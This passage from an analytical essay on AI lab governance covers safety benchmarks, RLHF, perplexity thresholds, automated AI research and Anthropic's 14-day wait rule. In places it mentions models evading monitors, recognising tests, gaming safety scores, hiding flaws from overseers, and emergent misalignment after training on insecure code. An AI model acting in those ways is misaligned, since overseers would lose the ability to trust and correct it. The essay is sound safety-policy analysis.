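The order of the projects matters too. If the lab completes two monitoring projects before pretraining, the gap falls to 1.5 and then to −1, meaning the safeguards are ahead, and pretraining raises it back to 4. If the lab pretrains first, the gap jumps to 9 and stays wide until the monitoring work is finished. Both schedules cost the same and end with a gap of 4, but pretraining first leaves the lab with a model it cannot safely handle for months.

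Uncertainty about c makes safety work look less efficient without making it pointless. Suppose the monitoring project's c has a one-in-five chance of being 3.5 and is otherwise 0.5. Its average c is then 1.1, so each such project narrows the gap by 1.9 on average, and the lab needs three of them to offset pretraining. The monitoring project would still narrow the gap on average as long as the chance of a c of 3.5 stayed below five in six.

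It makes more sense to estimate a separate safety gap for each kind of danger than one overall gap, and to focus on the widest. A lab may have excellent safeguards against chemistry misuse and poor ones against agents that escape their test environments, and its chemistry safeguards don't reduce the risk of escape.

The lab's estimate of S also depends on evidence, so it can fall even if the model hasn't changed. If red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) discover a way around a safeguard, the lab has to lower its estimate, but the gap was already that wide before they found it. Blaming the red team's project for widening the gap would discourage the work that keeps the lab's estimates accurate.

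### Whether safety benchmarks can supply s

Benchmark scores are the obvious source for these numbers. A team reports that its method raised a safety score by ten points, and management counts the ten points as s. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such scores measure anything separate from general capability. Its models are now old, so the exact figures are out of date, but a lab could repeat the method on current models.

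They took the scores of dozens of language models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the models differ most, to reduce each model's scores to a single number for general capability. This number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 26 chat models' scores. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general capability.

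| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
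| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA were ordinary capability tests, and a lab could have raised its scores on both by training a bigger model, without any safety research. Where the correlations were negative, more capable models behaved worse, so general progress was lowering the safeguard level in those respects.

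Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains, which can happen without bad intentions. They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting one half of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety result. Scores on that half had a 76.8% correlation with capability, and the test's designers had included it only as a comparison for the other half.

They also collected the arguments researchers give for and against working on each area, and found that these arguments poorly predicted which benchmarks would turn out to be separate from capability. Research proposals consist mostly of such arguments, so a plausible explanation of why a project counts as safety work is weak evidence about its effect on the safety gap.

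But a correlation across different models doesn't measure what one project does to one model. The paper illustrates this with calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across chat models, so it is nearly useless for comparing their calibration. It may still work well for comparing two calibration methods on a single model, because the model's underlying ability is then roughly constant.

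To estimate c and s before committing much computing power, a lab can train two copies of a small model, one with the new method and one without, and test both for capability and safety. The comparison itself takes some computing power, and the method may behave differently at full scale. The comparison comes after the lab first decides to try the idea, but before researchers request a large share of the chips.

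Later work has made s easier to isolate, at least for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), by several of the same researchers, asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again under pressure to say something else, and counts a lie when the two answers conflict. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and simple interventions made models somewhat more honest. Here it seems possible to measure s and to increase it without much c, though lying under pressure in a test is a narrow part of what safeguards have to handle.

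### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Benchmarks like MT-Bench give higher scores to answers that people prefer, and training models to give such answers began largely as safety research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the original model is trained to produce outputs that the second model predicts people will prefer. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used it in 2017 to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. They wanted a way to train systems on goals that people can recognise but can't write down.

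OpenAI later applied RLHF to its language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred answers from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in a similar way, so a technique from safety research became part of a very popular product.

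Christiano defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023). He argued that researchers need working basic alignment methods before they can make progress on harder ones, such as using AI to help people evaluate outputs they could not judge alone. He thought RLHF had added little to commercial progress, because training a model on good examples worked nearly as well and other companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also worried about an overhang. If nobody had made models easy to use, people would have underestimated them for longer, and the eventual catch-up would have been more abrupt.

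Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that ChatGPT had just succeeded and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the chat format and easy public access mattered more, and that people had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected a version trained only on good dialogues would have had much the same effect.

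Much of this is a disagreement about c. Christiano counted only the capability that would not have appeared without the research, which is the right thing to count. Critics such as Habryka pointed to an indirect effect, in which RLHF made products attractive and the products brought in money for bigger models. The gap calculation leaves out this effect unless the lab includes the later pretraining run. In my invented numbers, a safety project with c = 0.5 looks excellent if the lab ignores that its revenue pays for another project with c = 6.

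Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred RLHF models to ones trained only on written examples, so Habryka had a point about the technique's value. But their comparison can't show how many people used ChatGPT because of that difference. Christiano warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Ren and colleagues later found that some of the best models without any chat training beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so the scores that RLHF teams were raising partly reflected raw ability.

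The dispute also points to a bias in how labs choose safety projects. People who care only about the product may still give chips to a safety technique that improves it, while a technique that only makes a model easier to supervise has to compete for chips on its safety value alone. Under ordinary budgeting, a lab will probably end up with safety projects whose c is high.

### General capabilities arrive together

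Everything so far assumes that a lab can tell which capability a project will add. This is doubtful because pretraining improves many abilities together, whether or not anyone wanted them. If most progress happens this way, a lab can control how much capability it adds but can't limit it to the safe kind.

OpenAI published unusually direct evidence for this in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Pachocki, reports how well the company's models predict text they did not see in training. The measure is the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and lower is better. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, a value of 0.99 means the model's uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of one) is about the same as in a choice among 2.7 equally likely options. At 0.8, the number of options is about 2.2.

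Small differences in this score have accompanied large changes in what models can do. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could use step-by-step reasoning productively. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and they started producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results when it moved to a model at about 0.76. He writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels.

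He expects more new capabilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them. This is a serious problem for estimating the gap, because a lab can't show that its safeguards are adequate for an ability nobody has thought of.

Perhaps the lab could at least forecast how big c will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. A forecast made in January by extending the old trend would have badly underestimated the year's drop. At the new rate, the score would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, but that rate is based on less than a year of models and could easily change again.

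People inside OpenAI may have foreseen the acceleration, because OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term investments in research and computing power. The company set those research priorities before anyone knew that the resulting models would be dangerous at hacking.

The list of thresholds is weaker evidence for bundling than it appears. Pachocki matched abilities to scores after the fact, using one company's models. OpenAI also trained its models specifically on reasoning and programming during this period, so pretraining can't fully explain what they could do in mathematics and cybersecurity.

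Some evidence also suggests that labs can keep specific knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after extensive further training designed to teach it, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering probably works best for specialised facts. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so filtering out everything useful to a hacker would also make a model worse at programming.

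### How far to trust the perplexity figures

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of the measure. Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It also misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increase what a model can do. Because some text is inherently unpredictable, nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and he expects that small improvements near that floor will bring larger jumps in ability. A drop of 0.01 therefore doesn't represent a fixed gain in capability, and a lab couldn't simply use perplexity as the scale for C.

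Perplexity also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that two equally capable models can get very different scores if they divide text differently. He adds that perplexity can't predict what an agent will do with access to a company's systems, and would prefer that labs test models on tasks in isolated environments.

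*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. This can happen because confident mistakes raise perplexity sharply. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gets nine right and is 99.9% sure of every answer, while the other gets eight right and is 80% sure of every answer. The first has an average loss of 0.69 and the second 0.50, so the less accurate model has the lower perplexity.

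Comparison between companies is possible but rough. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said labs' scores are not directly comparable. This problem matters most for Pachocki's proposal that labs agree on common limits based partly on perplexity. The measure is more useful when a single lab compares its own models on the same data, provided the tokenizer stays the same.

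### Whether post-training is more selective

OpenAI's curve also provides the best evidence against the bundling argument. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and the move to reasoning models. If most of that progress came from stages in which engineers choose what to reward, OpenAI had far more choice over what its models got good at than Pachocki's thresholds imply.

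The measure is most doubtful in the flat stretch. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, later models would look worse than they were, and real pretraining progress would look like a plateau. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, partly because the test sample is small.

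Other evidence, from Epoch AI, supports his reading. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for post-training. That changed around September 2024, when researchers found effective ways to scale up post-training. OpenAI focused on post-training for GPT-5 because the returns were better, and as a result GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and much larger model.

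GPT-4.5 was a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, believes OpenAI thought it was worse at programming than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Josh You also estimated that a pretraining run big enough to continue the old scaling trend would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. OpenAI had commercial reasons to favour post-training, and safety doesn't seem to have been a factor, but the episode shows that a lab can change which stage of training its progress comes from.

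Labs' models also have different strengths. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham of Epoch analysed scores across many benchmarks. General capability explained most of the pattern, as Ren and colleagues had found. The next largest difference was that some models were strong at agentic work (acting through tools over many steps) but weaker at vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude models stood out for this. So a company's choices do affect its models' strengths, but the effect is modest compared with the large component that models share.

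Post-training has its own side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, claiming, for example, that AI should enslave humans. Even a well-targeted research project can therefore have an unintended negative s.

Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that a model already gained in pretraining. Pachocki describes it this way, as "targeted elicitation" of latent capabilities. If he is right, a lab that pretrains a very strong model but declines to train it for hacking still has a model that someone could train for hacking later, perhaps easily. That could be a product team next year or a thief with a copy of the model. The lab should then count at least some of the latent ability in C, which makes selective post-training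 less valuable than it first appears.

### Judging proposals under this uncertainty

Pretraining and post-training proposals need different treatment. For a pretraining project, an estimate of s should start at zero or below. OpenAI expects that as perplexity falls further, the main current methods of auditing alignment will get worse and models will more often recognise when they are being tested. In the invented example, if pretraining's s were −1 rather than 1, the gap would grow from 4 to 11 instead of 9, and the lab would need three monitoring projects to make up for it.

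Nobody can list the abilities a larger pretraining run will produce, so safeguards for particular abilities won't be enough. The lab also needs safeguards that work whatever the model turns out to be good at, such as secure test environments and monitors that have caught models actively trying to evade them. It needs these before the run starts, with some margin, because c could be several times what the recent trend implies.

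A post-training proposal allows a more detailed estimate. The team can name the skill it wants to improve and the related skills most likely to improve with it, such as hacking for a programming project. It can write down a forecast, then train two copies of a small model and measure all of these skills. After a year of such forecasts, the lab would know how wrong its estimates of c and s usually are and which teams tend to overrate their own projects.

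## Deciding how fast to automate AI research

Skill at AI research upsets such forecasts more than any other skill, because a model that has it changes the pace of all the lab's other projects. Automated AI research means using AI systems to develop more capable ones, and a lab can do this to varying degrees.

A lab has to choose how much of its AI research to automate, and how quickly. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes a spectrum of automation. At the modest end, models make the calculations on a lab's chips more efficient and write code to filter data, as they have for years. At the far end, which he calls full recursive self-improvement, each model builds its successor without any human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that any company that tried it would be acting dangerously.

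### How the loop works and when it sustains itself

A lab finishes a model, and its researchers use it to write training code, run experiments and analyse results. They find improvements sooner than they would have without it and build them into the next model. That model is a better research assistant, and the process repeats.

Any lab that uses its own models for research has a loop of this kind, but the loop doesn't have to speed up, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors examined when such a loop sustains itself. In a simple version of the condition, each new model makes research *a* times as fast as the previous model did, and each new generation takes *d* times as much research as the last. Each cycle then lasts *d*/*a* times as long as the one before. If *a* is larger than *d*, the cycles get shorter and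 the loop sustains itself. If *d* is larger, the cycles get longer, even though each model speeds up research more than the last.

In this invented example the first cycle takes 240 days and *a* is always 1.5.

| Growth in difficulty (*d*) | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 | Cycle 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 240 days | 192 | 154 | 123 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 240 days | 240 | 240 | 240 | 240 |
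| 1.8 | 240 days | 288 | 346 | 415 | 498 |

In the bottom row, research goes about five times as fast in the fifth cycle as in the first, yet the lab takes twice as long to finish a model. So a large speed-up from AI is not enough to show that a loop sustains itself. A lab also needs to estimate *d*, which it could do from its records of how much work each past gain required.

The top row can't continue forever either. Better models don't make a training run finish sooner on the same chips, and some experiments have to run one after another. If AI does 80% of a 240-day cycle ten times as fast and the other 48 days stay the same, the cycle takes 67 days, which is 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the cycle would still take 48 days.

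### What the labs report about themselves

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that month that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it is "making strong progress" toward a system that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

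The same month, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" with people supervising. The estimated share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. This is a practical way to classify a huge amount of work, but a model may share the blind spots of the models it is rating and attribute to them work that a person steered. If the lab also changed raters between February and August, some of the rise could come from that change. Anthropic could check for both problems by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by rating old work again with the new rater.

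Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. These dates may be too early, because the remaining work is probably harder to automate than the first quarter of the work was. But even if they are off by a year, Anthropic has to decide soon how much it wants to automate.

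An older figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported in June that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic called the increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, and lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

In *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa thought Anthropic wanted to keep going at full speed and did not mean its call for a slowdown option. The company had confidentially filed to go public days before it published the warning, and investors tend to like rapid progress.

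Anthropic also has a reason to report less acceleration than it sees, because a high figure could push it past a threshold in its own safety policy. In a public report in August, it said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR worked out from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

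METR (2026) had already said in a May review that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down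 a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, scores rise about as much in one year as they previously did in two.

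Other reasonable analyses gave acceleration factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor was 1.4. METR suggested two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

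METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain because other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If the acceleration means the increase over the old rate, then AI's share is 80% of 0.9, or 0.72, and AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Applying the 80% guess to the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4 times.

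Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI models as assistants. METR concluded that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". So Anthropic seems to be well short of full recursive self-improvement, and people still make most of the important choices.

On whether ideas are getting harder to find, METR had expected that diminishing returns and the need for ever more compute would make a large acceleration unlikely. It saw no strong diminishing returns, and no limit on algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments that would stop progress in the next 12 months. This is some evidence that *d* is small for now, but METR was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more data.

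Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other developers how to go faster.

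His argument has some force, since a list of the methods that work best is valuable to anyone trying to build the same loop. But redacting it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, and METR acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. In METR's favour, its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and they still disagreed among themselves about how to interpret the evidence when they published.

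### Why the measures disagree

In September, weeks before METR finished, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace. The labs' other figures range from 26% to twelvefold, but the measures count different things.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research intern | Length of well-defined tasks a system can do | A few days of a skilled researcher's time | OpenAI |
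| R&D Automation Index | Share of research work that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Code per engineer | Quantity of code | About 8 times the earlier rate | Anthropic |
| Staff polls | How much more productive people feel | About 12 times | Anthropic employees |
| AECI growth | Benchmark progress against the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

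The staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated it as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because faster individuals don't make a whole company equally faster. The twelvefold and twofold figures could both be right. If AI made people 12 times as fast at about 55% of the work that determines progress and did nothing for the rest, the company would go twice as fast.

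*My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from the spring, put the research engineering speed-up at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. Engineering is only part of research, so a 1.6 times speed-up there would normally speed up overall progress by less. METR's finding is therefore well above what this observer would probably have predicted.

The disagreement between METR and Anthropic over doubling is smaller than it looks. Anthropic tested whether a doubling had lasted, while METR estimated the pace as of October, and METR's range includes values well below two. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 because it added new models that Anthropic had not released, three of which finished training between July and October.

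A few new data points raised the estimate, so a few disappointing models could lower it again. Still, Anthropic's researchers use the unreleased models, so leaving them out would make the estimate less relevant to the lab's own decision.

The exact figure matters because of the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that, on her reading of the new assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A lab that ties its safeguards to a doubling of research speed should decide beforehand which measure counts, which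 models to include and how long the doubling has to last, so that its staff can't settle these questions after seeing the result.

### The case for automating quickly

Many of the reasons for automating AI research, such as better medicine and faster science, apply to building any capable AI. The argument specific to automation is that the same systems can do safety research. Few people can do this work, but a lab can run thousands of copies of a model. OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to use AI this way, and Anthropic has been studying automated alignment researchers, AI agents that work on alignment problems.

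The argument is strongest for safety work that has a clear test of success. Researchers can check whether an attack gets past a safeguard, whether a monitor catches planted misbehaviour, and whether a security flaw is real. METR found that AI speeds up progress on well-specified tasks, and safety research has many of them. A lab could have agents attack its test environments around the clock and fix whatever they find before a new model goes into them.

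Safety researchers also need capable models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because models then could not deceive anyone in a significant way or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are a rich source of evidence about how alignment fails. This argument supports having built today's models, but it gives weaker support for building the next ones quickly, since researchers have only begun to learn from the ones they have.

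Amodei also thinks a leading company can do more to improve other labs, which compete with it for staff and copy the practices that attract them. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic used automation to stay ahead, its rivals would have a stronger reason to automate too, so his argument depends on how much they would also copy its safety practices.

### The case against

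Automation can widen the gap between capabilities and safeguards even if it speeds up research on both equally. Suppose a lab adds 6 units of capability and 4 units of safeguards each year, so the gap grows by 2. If automation doubles both, the lab adds 12 and 8, and the gap grows by 4. With capability research doubled, safety research would have to be two and a half times as fast to keep the gap growing by only 2 each year, and three times as fast to stop it growing.

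Automation may speed up capability research more than safety research, because agents do best when they have a score to raise. Capability research usually produces one, but the hardest safety questions often don't. For example, nobody has a reliable test for whether a model that behaves well in every evaluation would also behave well when it thought nobody was watching. An agent given a number to improve on such a question may raise the number without solving the problem. Ren and colleagues found that many human-made safety benchmarks already mostly measured capability, and agents that raised such scores faster would give a lab false confidence sooner.

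A model that does AI research may also be untrustworthy. If a lab uses a model to study whether models deceive their overseers, it needs to know that the model doing the study isn't hiding anything, which is close to the question the study is meant to answer. A flawed model could unintentionally pass its flaws on to its successor by choosing training data or graders that seem fine to it. People can check the work, but checking takes time, and a lab under pressure will be tempted to use another model as the checker.

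Outside assessment is already slower than model development. METR published its view of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two more, and METR's figures suggested that models were improving at nearly twice the old rate. If development cycles shortened further, assessors would always be judging a model that the lab no longer used for its most important work.

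Amodei accepts much of this. In September he wrote that progress had sped up since the summer mainly because AI had become better at building the next generation of AI, and that without limits this could outpace people's ability to understand and control these systems. He thought companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". He also worried that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

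Amodei's main disagreement with those who want to stop is over whether careful work can make the risk small. He says it can, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or how the company would find out that it was wrong. The second objection seems more serious, because an automated lab would learn of its mistake partly from its own models' research. Anthropic should therefore say in advance what finding, and from whom, would make it stop.

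### Whether a lab can automate only its safety research

Training a model to do safety research also makes it better at capability research, because both consist of reading papers, writing code, running experiments and interpreting results. For example, a model trained in RL environments built from past safety projects will also get better at the same tasks in capability projects. Automating safety research while keeping people in charge of capability research is an attractive compromise, but a lab can't achieve it by training a model that has only safety research skills.

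The lab can still control how it uses the model. It can give only safety and security teams accounts on the newest model, restrict which code and data those accounts can reach, and log the purpose of every large job. It can also limit computing power, because an agent that generates thousands of ideas for a better training method can do little with them without chips to test them. These controls are ordinary company administration, and a lab could set them up in weeks.

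Safety and capability teams' results are much harder to keep apart than their accounts, since a safety team's monitoring tools can end up as graders in training. A lab could prevent this by keeping safety results from its capability teams, but those teams also need the results to make their models safer. The lab would have to decide case by case which results to share, and the people deciding would have to understand the work well enough to foresee how it could be used.

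Some kinds of safety work do less than others to advance capabilities. Securing internal systems makes a model harder to steal but does little to make it smarter. Testing whether a sandbox can contain an agent and auditing a finished model for hidden goals also do little to advance capabilities. Work on reward signals, oversight of long tasks and error detection advances them much more, because it improves training. A lab that wanted automation to narrow its safety gap could start by automating the first group and leave the second to human researchers.

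The case for automating AI research depends on how much of the extra research goes to safety, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified that share there. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the work before METR reached a conclusion. The reason may have been harmless, such as lack of time or the difficulty of sorting projects into two groups. A lab that makes this case for automation should be prepared to publish the split, with its definitions, at least once a year.

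### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic adopted the first concrete limit on the loop on 30 November, alongside its delay to pretraining. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for work meant to make later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the passage on this rule in full. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and "a first small step".

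The rule is narrower than a pause. During the 14 days, staff can still train other models and use older models for capability research. They can also use the new model for safety research, because the ban covers only work aimed at capabilities. That exemption is sensible in itself, since without it the lab couldn't use its best tool for finding security flaws during the period when it knows least about the new model.

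But the ban depends on what a project is for, and researchers can honestly describe many projects as either safety or capability work. A team could use the new model to improve its error-detection tools as a safety project, then use those tools to grade the next model's training. It could have the new model clean up the code that runs experiments and call this a reliability fix, though the cleanup would also speed up capability experiments. The new model could also write a long list of research ideas under a heading such as "risks from future training methods", and the capability team could start on the list on day 15.

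The 14-day wait may also start too late. A lab tests saved copies of a model while training continues, and a strong copy may be useful for research weeks before training officially ends. If the 14 days start at the end of training and the rule doesn't cover earlier copies, the lab could get most of the benefit before the wait begins. Someone also has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", and a series of small updates might never clearly do so.

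A lab could close most of these gaps by listing what the new model may do during the wait, instead of judging each use by its purpose. The list might allow security fixes, test attacks on safeguards and audits of the model itself, and bar everything else, including changes to training code. Someone outside the research teams would approve additions. This would block some useful safety work, but only for two weeks.

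Amodei wants lawmakers to adopt a much stricter rule. He proposes an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wait is one of five elements in his framework for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and a broader limit on the pace of development.

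### How much time a wait buys

Suppose a lab would need *W* days to get from one model to the next at the old research speed, the new model makes research *s* times as fast, and the wait is *w* days. The lab works at the old speed during the wait, then does the remaining *W* − *w* days' worth of research at the new speed. The whole cycle takes *w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s* days.

The table uses *W* = 240 as an illustration, not as an estimate for any lab. The 75-day column is the middle of Amodei's range.

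| Speed-up from the new model (*s*) | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 75 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 120 days | 127 | 150 | 157.5 | 165 |
| 10 times | 24 days | 36.6 | 78 | 91.5 | 105 |

When the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait adds 7 days to the cycle, or 6%, because the lab still works at half the new speed during the wait. When the new model makes research ten times as fast, the same wait adds 12.6 days and lengthens the cycle by half. A 75-day wait lengthens the cycle by less than a third when research speed doubles, but makes it almost four times as long when research is ten times as fast.

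So the wait slows a lab's research little while AI is only a good assistant and a lot once the loop is fast, which is when the delay is most valuable. This is a strong argument for the wait, because a lab can adopt a long one now, before it knows whether a tenfold speed-up will ever happen, and give up only a modest amount of research. Adopting one after the speed-up would be much harder, since each day of waiting would then mean losing ten days of research at the old speed.

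A wait may slow a lab less than the table suggests, because labs often work on several generations of models at once and the wait may fall in a period when chips, not researchers, are holding up the next model. The formula also works only while *w* is shorter than *W*. If earlier models have already brought the cycle down to 24 days, a lab under a 75-day wait can finish the next model using the old one before the wait ends, and then start on another. Because the wait limits which model does the research but not how many models the lab trains, a law meant to hold back a very fast loop would need to limit the number of models too.

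### Häggström's objection

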